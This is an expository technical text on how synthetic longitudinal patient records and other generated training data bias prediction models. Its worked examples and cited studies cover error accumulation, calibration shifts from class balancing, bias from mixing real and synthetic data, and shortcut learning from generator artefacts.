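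Some theoretical results suggest that errors accumulate even faster. Jarrett and colleagues prove that when a generator learns only from real histories, the gap in quality between real and synthetic sequences can grow with T², because quality is summed over all the steps and an early mistake can spoil every later one. With e = 0.001, an average of up to 4.9 steps in a 100-step history come at or after the first mismatch. In a 200-step history the figure is 18.8, nearly four times as many. If training also covers the histories that the generator itself produces, the gap grows only with T. Jarrett and colleagues built a generator on this principle, and it performed about as well as existing ones on real datasets.

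In many real processes, the effect of an error fades. In the two-state example, tomorrow's state depends only on today's, so a wrongly generated switch leaves the patient in an ordinary state and the sequence continues normally. A false diagnosis of a chronic disease is more harmful because it stays in the history and can affect every later step.

### Dates that collide

Generators that produce a patient's records together, instead of one after another, avoid this accumulation but make timing errors of their own. In *Seq2Synth*, Kwon, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators on 13 datasets, including bank records, shop sales, heart traces and bicycle hire. They scored how well each generator matched the overall distribution of values, and separately scored the dates by checking for records in the wrong order, duplicate times and irregular gaps in series that should be regular.

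ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, scored 0.95 out of 1 for the values in a set of bank records but only 0.59 for the dates. Across the seven main datasets, the generators' rankings on values and on dates had an average correlation of 0.36. In 36% of pairs, the generator that did better on values did worse on dates.

The step-by-step generators generally kept events within a sequence in order better than the others did, which is some evidence that error accumulation is not the deciding factor. But their advantage was not consistent. REaLTabFormer, which generates one item at a time, had the best date score on the bank records (0.91) and the worst on the Walmart sales data (0.46).

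Sorting the records or forbidding impossible dates during generation can fix some of these faults, but neither recovers the real gaps between events. If a generator puts three monthly payments on the same day, sorting them will not spread them over three months.

### Predicting the average next value

Some step-by-step generators output a single number at each step and learn by minimising its squared error. The prediction that minimises this error is the average of the possible next values. If a patient's next blood pressure reading is equally likely to be 120 or 160, the generator outputs 140, a reading the patient never has. It then treats 140 as part of the history when it predicts the next average.

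*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, October 2026) compared two generators of this kind with two that produce a whole sequence at once. Its first test used an artificial series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise. The noise averages zero, so the best single prediction is ρ times the last value. A generator that outputs this prediction at every step has multiplied its starting value by ρ^m after m steps, and the variance across its sequences has shrunk to ρ^(2m) of the original. With ρ = 0.9, only 12% of the variance is left after ten steps.

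Their second test used computer simulations of a molecule dissolved in a liquid. The series was the energy gap between two electronic states, which fluctuates over time. Each generator learned from one simulated run of 100,000 time points and then produced 1,000 sequences of 1,024 points. Huang and colleagues compared these with a reference set 100 times larger than the training data. For both the values and the changes from one step to the next, the error is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the generated and reference data. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The last column gives the error in the spectrum, which describes how strongly the series fluctuates at each frequency.

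| Generator | Method | Values | Step-to-step changes | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Whole sequence | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Variational autoencoder | Whole sequence | 0.006 | 0.239 | 0.306 |
| Transformer | One value at a time | 0.179 | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| Convolutional network | One value at a time | 0.372 | 0.065 | 0.180 |

The step-by-step generators produced values in too narrow a range. The variational autoencoder had the best distribution of values but got the changes from one value to the next badly wrong, much as the two-state generator got the frequencies right but the episode lengths wrong. Only the diffusion model was accurate on all three.

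The size of the problem depends on how predictable the series is. In the artificial series, when each value was only weakly related to the one before, the transformer's spectrum error was 6.06, compared with 0.0005 for the diffusion model. When successive values were almost identical, the transformer's error was 0.009 and the diffusion model's was 0.003.

This comparison does not show that step-by-step generation is worse in general, because the collapse comes from predicting one average value. Huang and colleagues note that a model that predicts a distribution and samples from it would reproduce their artificial series exactly, but they did not test such models. Most autoregressive generators of health records sample each code, so they should not collapse in this way.

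Generators can still lose variability if sampling favours likely events too strongly. If a generator always chose the most likely next state for the two-state patient, the patient would never change. Half the synthetic patients would stay stable and half would stay unstable, although the overall frequencies would still be correct.

Huang and colleagues also found that synthetic data clearly helped. Their diffusion model learned from 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation, and statistics from its output were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of real simulation. Accuracy stopped improving after about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data. A generator can smooth out some of the noise in a small sample, but drawing more records from it adds no information about the molecule.

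### Links between visits in a nutrition study

The DONALD study has followed the diet and health of children in Dortmund since 1985. Kühnel, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic data generation for a longitudinal cohort study*, fitted generators to the records of 1,312 of its participants. Each participant had up to 16 yearly visits between the ages of 3 and 18, with 33 variables recorded at each visit.

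The first generator, VAMBN, trained a separate variational autoencoder for each group of variables at each visit. A Bayesian network then learned how the compressed versions depended on one another. VAMBN could therefore reproduce a link between two visits only if the compression preserved it and the network captured it.

The synthetic data reproduced single variables well but the links between visits badly. Sugar provided 27.0% of the children's energy on average in the real data and 26.1% in the synthetic data. But the variable recording whether a child's mother has had 12 years of schooling, which can change from no to yes but not back, often switched back and forth in the synthetic data. The study's calendar also didn't advance consistently with the children's ages, so a synthetic child could grow a year older between visits while the calendar moved backwards.

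Kühnel and colleagues then changed the design so that one autoencoder read all the visits for a group of variables together. They tested versions with an ordinary network and with an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. For each generator, they calculated the correlation between every pair of variables, including pairs at different visits, and divided the total size of the errors in the synthetic data's correlations by the total size of the real correlations. A score of 0 means the correlations match exactly, and data with no correlations would score about 1. The first generator scored 0.86, the ordinary network 0.74 and the LSTM 0.70.

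The LSTM version made only a few errors in the mothers' schooling, but its score of 0.70 means most of the correlation structure was still wrong. The benefit of the LSTM may depend on the number of visits. On an Alzheimer's dataset with only four visits, the original generator scored 0.546 and the LSTM version 0.541, so the new design had little to correct.

The grouping of variables also determined which trends the synthetic data reproduced. In the real data, children's consumption of added sugar fell over the years of the study. The synthetic data showed no change over time when the calendar date and added sugar were in different groups, but roughly reproduced the fall when they were in the same group. A generator designed this way can therefore lose a relationship that its designers didn't expect to matter.

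The time trend was statistically significant in 22% of generated datasets with 1,312 synthetic participants and in all of those with 10,000. Kühnel and colleagues recommend the larger samples because the results are more stable. But the generator still learned from only 1,312 children, so adding synthetic participants makes the trend significant more often without adding evidence about real children.

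### Irregular gaps and missing values

Real children in the DONALD study missed visits, and some had not yet reached 18. VAMBN represents missed visits internally, but the synthetic data contained none until Kühnel and colleagues removed some visits afterwards. Leaving out missed visits is enough to change the age distribution. The average age across the real visits was 9.3 years, because there were fewer records of older children. Across the synthetic visits it was 10.6, close to the 10.5 expected if every child attended every year from 3 to 18.

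Missing values do more damage when they are missing for reasons related to the patient's health. Suppose doctors order a blood test on 80% of a patient's unstable days and 20% of the stable days. If patients spend half their days in each state, 80% of the days with a test are unstable days. A generator that adds tests at random on half of all days gets the number of tests right, but only 50% of its test days are unstable. A sequence model trained on its output can't learn that ordering the test is itself a warning sign.

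Gaps between visits are also informative, so Li and colleagues designed SynEHR to model them explicitly. Compared with earlier generators, it reduced the error in the distribution of times between visits by 10.9% on MIMIC-III, so most of that error remained. Its gains in reproducing diagnoses, drugs and procedures over time were smaller, at 2.5%, 3.0% and 0.9%.

*Evaluation metrics for temporal preservation in synthetic longitudinal patient data* (2026) reports that synthetic records can match the distribution of each variable while distorting individual patients' trajectories and the pattern of measurement times. Several types of generator had difficulty with sparse measurements and with generated times that did not fit the original schedule.

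### Histories that end too soon

A generator can wrongly treat the end of a record as a change of state. Suppose it learns from only the first ten days of each two-state patient's record. An episode that starts on the first day lasts 10 days on average, but its average recorded length is 6.5 days. If the generator treats every cut-off as a change of state, it estimates the daily chance of change as 1/6.5, or 15%, instead of 10%. Marking the cut-off episodes as unfinished avoids the error.

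CEHR-GPT cuts off patient histories after 512 tokens because its transformer can't process more. The average history in its training data has 148 tokens, so most histories fit. The longer ones belong mainly to people with chronic diseases and many visits, so the generator isn't trained on the later part of their illness. Pang and colleagues also left out patients with fewer than 20 tokens, so people who rarely see a doctor are missing.

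Their format has no token for death, so a synthetic history stops the same way whether the person died or moved to another city. A model trained on these records cannot learn to predict death, and one that treats everyone without a recorded death as a survivor would underestimate the risk of death.

Choices about which patients to include can have a similar effect. The synthetic diabetes records with age bands came from the same type of generator as Ortuño and colleagues' Andalusian cohort, which also has timing errors. Before training, the organisers of the prediction contest removed patients whose diabetes and amputation appeared at the same visit or at visits close together. This makes sense for a contest about predicting amputation from earlier diagnoses, but some people learn they have diabetes only when a complication brings them to hospital. A model trained on these records would have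 almost no examples of amputation soon after diagnosis.

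## How does the distortion turn into biased predictions?

Sequence models that predict an outcome usually train by lowering their average *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Take all the training patients who share one history h, and let s be the share of them who develop kidney disease. If the model predicts a risk of q for these patients, its average loss on them is

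−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals s. A model trained on synthetic records therefore aims at p_s(y | h), the risk among synthetic patients, and its bias on real patients with the same history is

bias(h) = p_s(y | h) − p_r(y | h)

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) point out in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* that the same holds for squared error and every other *proper scoring rule*, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one.

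In the earlier example, 30 in 100 real patients with a particular history develop kidney disease, but only 15 in 100 synthetic patients with that history do. On the synthetic patients, predicting 15% gives an average loss of 0.42 and predicting 30% gives 0.48, so training favours the wrong prediction. On real patients, predicting 30% gives the lower loss, 0.61 compared with 0.68 for 15%.

More synthetic records make the model more precise but no less biased. The share of synthetic patients with this history who develop the disease is typically within 4 percentage points of 15% in a sample of 100, and within 0.4 points in a sample of 10,000. Either way, the model predicts a risk about 15 points below the real one. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with generated curves, assumes that the bias stops shrinking beyond a certain number of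 synthetic curves.

Van Breugel and colleagues also measured how misleading it can be to test on synthetic patients (TSTS). They generated prostate cancer records using versions of CTGAN with different numbers of layers, and trained random forests on each set. On synthetic test patients, the deeper generators appeared to give much better training data. On real patients, the forests all performed about equally well, and the synthetic scores for the deeper generators vastly overstated their performance.

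### When only the mix of histories is wrong

A generator can produce too few patients with a certain history and still assign the right risk to every history. Then p_s(y | h) equals p_r(y | h), and the model is trained toward the correct predictions. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*.

In this case, the error comes from having too few synthetic examples of some patient histories. Suppose 1% of real patients but only 0.1% of synthetic ones have a history that carries a 20% risk. A set of 100,000 real records would include 1,000 such patients, and the typical random error in their observed risk would be 1.3 percentage points. The same number of synthetic records would include only 100, and the error would be 4 points. Generating more records does help in this case, since a million synthetic patients would include 1,000 with this history.

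In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in general that if the density ratio p_r / p_s has an upper limit, the error on real cases shrinks with the number of synthetic records at the same rate as it would with real ones, apart from a constant factor. If the synthetic data leave out some histories altogether, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the training data constrains the predictions for those histories, even with infinitely many records. This matters for health records because even HALO never produced 45% of the codes in MIMIC-III.

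Odunlami and colleagues also measured the worst case. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, they showed that a classifier can have an error rate of at most 0.5% on the synthetic images but 99.25% on the real ones. Such a classifier would not arise by accident, and across a range of ordinarily trained networks, errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together. In practice, then, models seem to extrapolate sensibly more often than the theorem guarantees.

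Limited model capacity causes a bias that extra records don't remove. A model too simple to tell two kinds of patient history apart has to give both the same risk. If the milder history carries a 10% risk and the more severe one 40%, and real patients split evenly between them, the best single prediction is 25%. If 90% of the synthetic patients have the milder history, the model learns to predict 13%, even though the synthetic data has the correct risk for each history. Its predictions for real patients are then 12 percentage points too low on average. Generators that leave out patients with many illnesses create this kind of mix, but a large network that can tell the histories apart should be less biased by it.

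### When only the outcome rate is wrong

A generator can reproduce patients with and without the disease perfectly, but in the wrong proportions. Researchers often change the proportions on purpose, as Theodorou and colleagues did when they added synthetic cancer patients until the two groups were the same size.

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for a patient with history h:

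p(y = 1 | h) / p(y = 0 | h) = [p(h | y = 1) / p(h | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the prevalence. The first bracket is the same in the real and synthetic data by assumption, so the wrong prevalence multiplies every patient's odds by one constant:

k = [π_s / (1 − π_s)] ÷ [π_r / (1 − π_r)]

With a real prevalence of 5% and a synthetic prevalence of 50%, k is 19. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The model learns odds of 19 to 9, which is a risk of 68%.

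| True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |

Multiplying all the odds by the same number leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the formula for any number of classes, with the example of a case-control study in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Anyone who knows the real prevalence can use the same formula to convert the predictions back. The conversion is simplest in log-odds, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses, because it adds the same number to every patient's score.

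### What balancing does to calibration

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of balancing the training data for logistic regression: deleting patients without the outcome (undersampling), copying patients with it (oversampling), and SMOTE. Only SMOTE creates synthetic records. Undersampling and oversampling mainly change the prevalence, so they are a good test of the odds formula.

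The main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the number that must be added to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. It is 0 for a well-calibrated model and negative when the predictions are too high. The formula predicts an intercept of −log k after balancing. In data on women with ovarian tumours, 19.2% of the training cases were malignant, which gives −1.44. The intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50 after balancing, compared with about 0.05 without it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. In simulations, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the outcome (the formula gives −4.6) and −2.1 or lower when 10% did (the formula gives −2.2).

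Balancing raised the share of malignant tumours that the model flagged at a 50% cut-off from about 30% to around 70%. Lowering the unbalanced model's cut-off to 19% had the same effect without changing its predicted probabilities.

These results covered only logistic regression. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks. Balancing changed the AUROC by −0.002 to −0.01. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. Here are the calibration intercepts for four of their models, beside the value the odds formula gives:

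| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Formula | Unbalanced | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Surviving sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | −0.46 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | +0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

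The formula is close for undersampling in every row. The sepsis intercepts are positive because survival is the common outcome, so balancing made the predicted probability of survival too low. For deaths within 48 hours, adding copied or interpolated patients shifted the predictions far less than the formula implies, probably because a flexible model can memorise the copies or learn to recognise the interpolated patients, and then the extra records barely affect its predictions for new patients.

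Resetting the intercept afterwards removed nearly all of the error in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations. But Andersen and colleagues also cite a 2025 simulation study of other machine-learning methods in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the error.

In *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) prove that whether balancing improves the ranking depends on the model. If the model can represent the true ranking, balancing doesn't change the target ranking. It can reduce random error, but synthetic patients who differ from real ones add bias. If the model is too restrictive to represent the true ranking, training produces an approximation that depends on the class proportions, so balancing can raise or lower the AUROC.

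The best counter-example, in favour of balancing, comes from recurrent networks. In *Augmentation of Electronic Medical Record Data for Deep Learning*, Kennedy, Dras and Gallego trained small recurrent networks on 52,770 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III to predict death in the unit, which happened in 6% of cases. Trained on the original proportions, the networks reached an AUROC of about 0.5, which means they had learned almost nothing. Copying the rare cases raised it to 0.73. Adding altered versions of real histories, made by shuffling events within short time windows and hiding or cutting parts of the record, raised it to 0.82. Calibration also improved, after a separate adjustment step. Because the networks were deliberately simple and learned so little without balancing, the gain may reflect the difficulty of training a small network more than a general benefit of balancing.

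Gains in accuracy need more caution than gains in AUROC. The unbalanced classifier in the cancer experiment was 49.7% accurate, but cancer patients made up only 2% of its training data. A model trained on such data would give most patients a predicted risk below the 50% cut-off, even if it ranked them well. Some of the rise to 93.1% may therefore come from the shift in the odds rather than from better ranking.

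### When the link between history and outcome is wrong

If the synthetic data get the risk wrong by different amounts for different histories, the model's probabilities and ranking are both unreliable. For example, suppose two equally common histories have real risks of 30% and 15%, and the generator swaps the two risks. A model that learned the real risks would have an AUROC of 0.61, but a model trained on the synthetic records has an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. No single adjustment to the odds will fix this.

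The generators described earlier provide less artificial examples. Synthea's patients never got their high blood pressure under control, and the GPT-OUTPAT heart failure patients all returned to hospital within 30 days.

Good coverage of the inputs doesn't compensate for systematic errors in the synthetic labels. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) splits the error of a least-squares model into parts and finds that these label errors contribute to the error separately from the information in the inputs, so the value of a synthetic dataset can't be judged from its inputs alone.

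A classifier's error rates on real and synthetic cases can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. Kua and Song (2026) use this bound in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*. If the distance is 5%, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of synthetic cases is wrong on at most 15% of real ones. For sequences, the bound is usually too loose to help much. In the two-state example, the distance reached 36% after only ten steps.

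### Mixing real and synthetic records

Many projects train on both kinds of record together. The model then aims at the risk in the pooled data. If λ is the synthetic share of the whole training set, the synthetic share of the records with history h is

w(h) = λ p_s(h) / [λ p_s(h) + (1 − λ) p_r(h)]

and the bias is that share times the difference in risk:

bias(h) = w(h) × [p_s(y | h) − p_r(y | h)]

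For example, a model might be trained on 100,000 real and 100,000 synthetic patients. A particular history occurs in 1% of the real patients and 2% of the synthetic ones, and the generator also exaggerates the disease risk for patients with this history, from 15% to 30%. The pooled data then contain 1,000 real patients with this history, 150 of whom develop the disease, and 2,000 synthetic ones, 600 of whom do. The model learns a risk of 750 / 3,000, or 25%, which is 10 percentage points too high. Synthetic records make up half of the pooled data but two thirds of the records with this history, because the generator produces it too often.

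If the generator had instead produced the history at a frequency of 0.001, real patients with that history would outnumber synthetic ones ten to one, and the bias would be only 1.4 points. So in mixed training, a generator does little harm to predictions for rare histories it drops, but a lot of harm to predictions for histories it overproduces with the wrong risk. Adding more synthetic data increases the bias. With ten synthetic patients for every real one, the prediction in the original example rises to 29%.

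In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) prove a matching result for linear models that learn from one record at a time. They assume that real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution but their labels follow different rules. If a share p of the records is synthetic, the excess error on real data levels off at a floor proportional to p² times the squared mismatch between the rules. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is about 1% of its value with synthetic labels alone, and with 50% it is about 25%. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't lower the floor, but training on the synthetic records before the real ones avoids it.

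Mixing synthetic data with real data can still improve predictions, because bias is only part of the error. Suppose only 10 real patients have a history with a true risk of 15%. The share of them who develop the disease typically differs from the true risk by 11 points. Adding 20 synthetic patients whose risk is 20% biases the model by 3 points but reduces its typical total error to about 8 points. With 1,000 real patients, adding 2,000 synthetic patients from the same generator raises the typical error from 1.1 points to 3.4.

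Kua and Song's experiments are consistent with this explanation. They trained four kinds of classifier on six image datasets, adding images from generators that had learned only from the classifier's own training set. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger estimated distance from the real images tended to help less. On two of the datasets, the most accurate kind of classifier also gained the least, presumably because it had less random error left to remove. Simple changes to the real images, such as cropping and flipping, matched most of the largest gains. Because the experiments used images rather than patient histories, they support the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size in health records.

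### Errors that travel along the sequence

Everything so far also applies to models of tabular data, but a sequence model can repeat a single learned error many times for the same patient. If a recurrent network has learned the wrong weight for one kind of event, the error enters its *internal state*, the running summary of the patient, every time the event occurs and carries over to later visits.

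Suppose 5% of patients develop a disease and, at every visit, a certain abnormal test result is 1.5 times as common among them as among other patients. If the results are otherwise independent, each abnormal result multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5. Now suppose a generator exaggerates the ratio to 2. After one abnormal result, a model trained on the generator's records predicts a risk of 10% instead of 7%, a small error. After five, it predicts 63% instead of 29%. A transformer would make the same kind of error, because it would also overestimate how much each abnormal result raises the risk.

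Errors can also carry over into forecasts further ahead, because the model often uses its own forecast for tomorrow as input when it predicts the day after. In the earlier example, a patient stays in the same state from one day to the next with probability 0.9 in the real data and 0.8 in the synthetic data. The table shows forecasts for a patient who is unstable today.

| Days ahead | Chance of being unstable: real | Chance of being unstable: predicted | Changes of state so far: real | Changes of state so far: predicted |
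|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 76% | 61% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 55% | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The bias in the patient's state grows to 15 percentage points by the third day and then fades, since both forecasts drift towards 50%. The predicted number of changes stays at twice the real number at every forecast length. Whether repeated errors matter therefore depends on what the forecast is for. They might not matter to a hospital estimating how many beds it needs, but they would badly mislead one estimating how many patients will deteriorate.

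An intensive-care model shows much the same pattern. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence model on MIMIC-IV and used it to generate 14 days of events for 670 patients, feeding each sampled event back in. The simulated stays averaged 2.92 days, against 2.80 in reality, and the share of patients in each state from hour to hour was also close. But 44.2% of simulated patients started breathing support, against 29.7% of real patients, and the episodes with a recorded end lasted 20.6 hours instead of 38.7. The model learned from real records, so synthetic data did not cause these errors, but they show that a forecast can get overall figures right while misjudging how often events happen and how long they last.

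Such errors build up at quite different rates in different models. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, built a model that carries an internal state forward in six-hour steps. Its calibration error generally grew with the number of steps, but its predicted risks stayed near the observed ones. *EHRWorld* (2026) found pronounced drift when general-purpose language models generate a whole hospital stay from their own output, and larger models were not reliably better. *EHR2Path* (2025) found that accuracy declined gradually, and performance was still stable 24 hours ahead on emergency, ordinary and intensive-care wards. A day is much shorter than the ten-year forecast for the woman with diabetes. All three models also learned from real records, so a model that starts with a generator's errors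 would have more error to carry forward.

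## When does a model learn the generator's artefacts instead of the task?

An artefact in the training data biases predictions when it occurs more often with one label than with the other, because a model can then use it as a shortcut. If a generator puts every visit on a Tuesday, for patients with and without the disease alike, the weekday does not help to predict the disease, and training does not push the model to use it. Artefacts easily become shortcuts when researchers add synthetic records only to the rarer class, as in the cancer experiment, because any artefact that distinguishes synthetic records from real ones then also predicts the label.

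### Evenly spaced visits

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,100 real patients, 100 of whom have a disease. To balance the classes, a researcher adds 900 synthetic patients with the disease, but the generator spaces all their visits evenly. Only 2% of the real patients in each class have evenly spaced visits, perhaps for a monthly injection.

| Group | With the disease | Without | Share with the disease |
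|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced visits, all training records | 902 | 20 | 98% |
| Evenly spaced visits, real patients only | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Other visits (all real patients) | 98 | 980 | 9% |

Among real patients, the spacing of visits is unrelated to the disease. In the training data, it nearly determines the label, since 902 of the 922 evenly spaced records are positive. A model that learns this proportion will give a real patient who visits at even intervals for monthly injections a risk of 98% instead of 9%.

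A model that ignored the spacing of visits would overestimate the risk for nearly all patients, because half of its training records are positive. A model that uses the spacing can in effect set the synthetic patients aside and learn the correct 9% risk for the rest. It then overestimates the risk for the few real patients whose visits are also evenly spaced, but overall scores barely change. If the model would otherwise have an AUROC of 0.80 on real patients, ranking everyone with evenly spaced visits at the top lowers it only to 0.79.

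If no real patient had evenly spaced visits, the artefact would make the synthetic records useless but would not bias the prediction for any real patient. The error would also disappear if the researcher added synthetic patients in the real proportions, 82 with the disease and 818 without. Then 84 of the 922 evenly spaced records, or 9%, would belong to patients with the disease.

*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) proves a general version of this. Let n and m be the numbers of real and synthetic patients with the disease, and let f(h) and g(h) be the probabilities of a history h among them. In terms of odds, the result is

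training odds = real odds × (n + m) / n × [n + m g(h) / f(h)] / (n + m)

The factor (n + m) / n is the constant k by which balancing multiplies every patient's odds, here 10. The last factor equals 1 if the generator produces the history as often as it really occurs. In the example it is 45.1 for evenly spaced visits and 0.1 for all others. The paper concludes that synthetic patients are either harmful or no more useful than giving the rare class more weight or changing the cut-off. This conclusion is too strong for small datasets, because the formula describes what a model learns from unlimited data. When data is limited, the reduction in random error from adding synthetic patients can outweigh the bias they introduce.

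### When real cases carry the artefact

Fake news detectors have learned a text generator's artefacts instead of the task. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of 4,169 true and 4,084 fake articles by human writers, plus 4,084 fake articles by ChatGPT, so all the generated text was in the fake class. Their ten detectors caught 98% to 100% of the generated fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

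To test whether generated fakes were easier to recognise as false, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors did much worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. They tended to classify generated text as fake whether or not it was true. Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data narrowed the gap.

Writing style was probably a weak guide to truth even before generated articles entered the fake class. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news fairly well (an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect) but fake from true news poorly (0.46).

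The harm from this shortcut grows with the share of true articles that have the artefact. A detector that treats machine-sounding prose as fake does little harm if journalists write unaided, but a lot if many of them edit their work with a language model. The harm in the hospital example would likewise grow if monthly injections became common.

### Why easy cues come first

A model trained on the hospital's data could learn both the spacing of visits and the real signs of the disease. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain why a cue that most of the training records share tends to dominate. They analysed linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, trained on data that fall into clusters. Such a network learns several separate patterns at different speeds. After training for a time t, the remaining error on a pattern is proportional to

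e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the training data push the network towards that pattern. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the value for the pattern that marks out one cluster is

λ = σ² + a d²

where a is the cluster's share of the records, d is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average spread of records within clusters.

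In the hospital's training set, synthetic patients with the disease make up 45% of the records and real patients with it make up 5%. Suppose each group forms a cluster with d = 1 and σ² = 0.1, so λ is 0.55 for the synthetic cluster and 0.15 for the real one. By the time the network has removed 99% of the error on the synthetic pattern, 28% of the error on the real pattern remains.

Longer training does not make the two patterns equally important. Lim and colleagues show that a pattern's final influence is a d / (σ² + a d²), which is 0.82 for the synthetic cluster and 0.33 for the real one. Both values would be close to 1 if the records within each cluster were almost identical, so the imbalance depends on the variation within clusters as well as on their size.

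Lim and colleagues also tested a larger image network, ResNet-18, on photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. The network followed labels that were easier for it to learn than the correct ones. They identified these labels from the network's predictions, so the two were bound to match, but they measured ease of learning separately. In a test with handwritten digits, a patch in the corner of the image became easier to learn as it grew from one pixel to 7 × 7. Conspicuous artefacts are therefore the most likely to become shortcuts. The theory covers linear networks and the tests used images, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to sequence models.

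Detectors of synthetic speech have learned a shortcut based on silence. In a standard training corpus, real and synthetic clips contain different amounts of silence because of how the dataset's makers prepared them, not because of how synthetic speech sounds. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) call a cue a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data (here, whether a clip is real or synthetic) and the model's internal representation encodes it.

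Adding four seconds of silence to the start of the synthetic test clips raised one detector's error score from 0.004 to about 0.26, where 0 is perfect. For a version also trained on a newer corpus with the same imbalance, the score rose from 0.006 to about 0.10, so the extra data reduced the detector's reliance on silence but did not eliminate it. A detector trained on clips with the silence trimmed at random was far less sensitive to the added silence, but its score was already 0.20 without it.

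### An artefact that made no measurable difference

An artefact can correlate with the label and still have no visible effect. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) audited GooseReason-0.7M, 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason about mathematics, code and science. To make each question, a program hides a passage from a real document and a language model writes plausible wrong replacements. Only the right answer is real text, so a model could learn to recognise generated text instead of reasoning.

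Xin first measured how well a classifier could tell real from generated answer options using five surface statistics: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and the mix of parts of speech. Over 315,499 options, the classifier's AUROC was 0.562. It was 0.584 for mathematics, 0.583 for science and 0.416 for code.

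This cue is weak. If the classifier's scores follow roughly a bell curve, picking the most real-looking of four options would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the hospital example, the spacing of visits alone separates the two classes in the training data with an AUROC of 0.94.

The right and wrong options for code have almost the same statistics, which partly explains the result. Xin checked ten code questions by hand and found that every wrong option was the right one with a single small change, such as < in place of >. This similarity does not explain a score below 0.5. That may be because the classifier had seen near-copies of its test options during training, with the opposite label. A simpler classifier, which is less able to memorise, scored 0.503 on code.

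To test whether a model uses the cue, Xin built a control version of the dataset in which another language model rewrote every option, right or wrong. For code, that model changed only names and formatting, to avoid repairing the errors. Xin then trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on the same number of control questions, rewarding each for choosing the right letter.

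Both models answered 900 new questions in three versions: the original, one with all the options rewritten, and one with all the options rewritten except a single wrong one. Xin expected a model that relied on provenance to choose the unrewritten option, and defined the gap as the resulting loss of accuracy.

| Training data | Original questions | All options rewritten | One wrong option restored | Gap |
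|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Rewritten (control) | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The model trained on the original data had a smaller gap than the control, by five questions out of 900. Its gap was larger only in science, by four questions out of 300. Xin concludes that the model did not use a detectable artefact.

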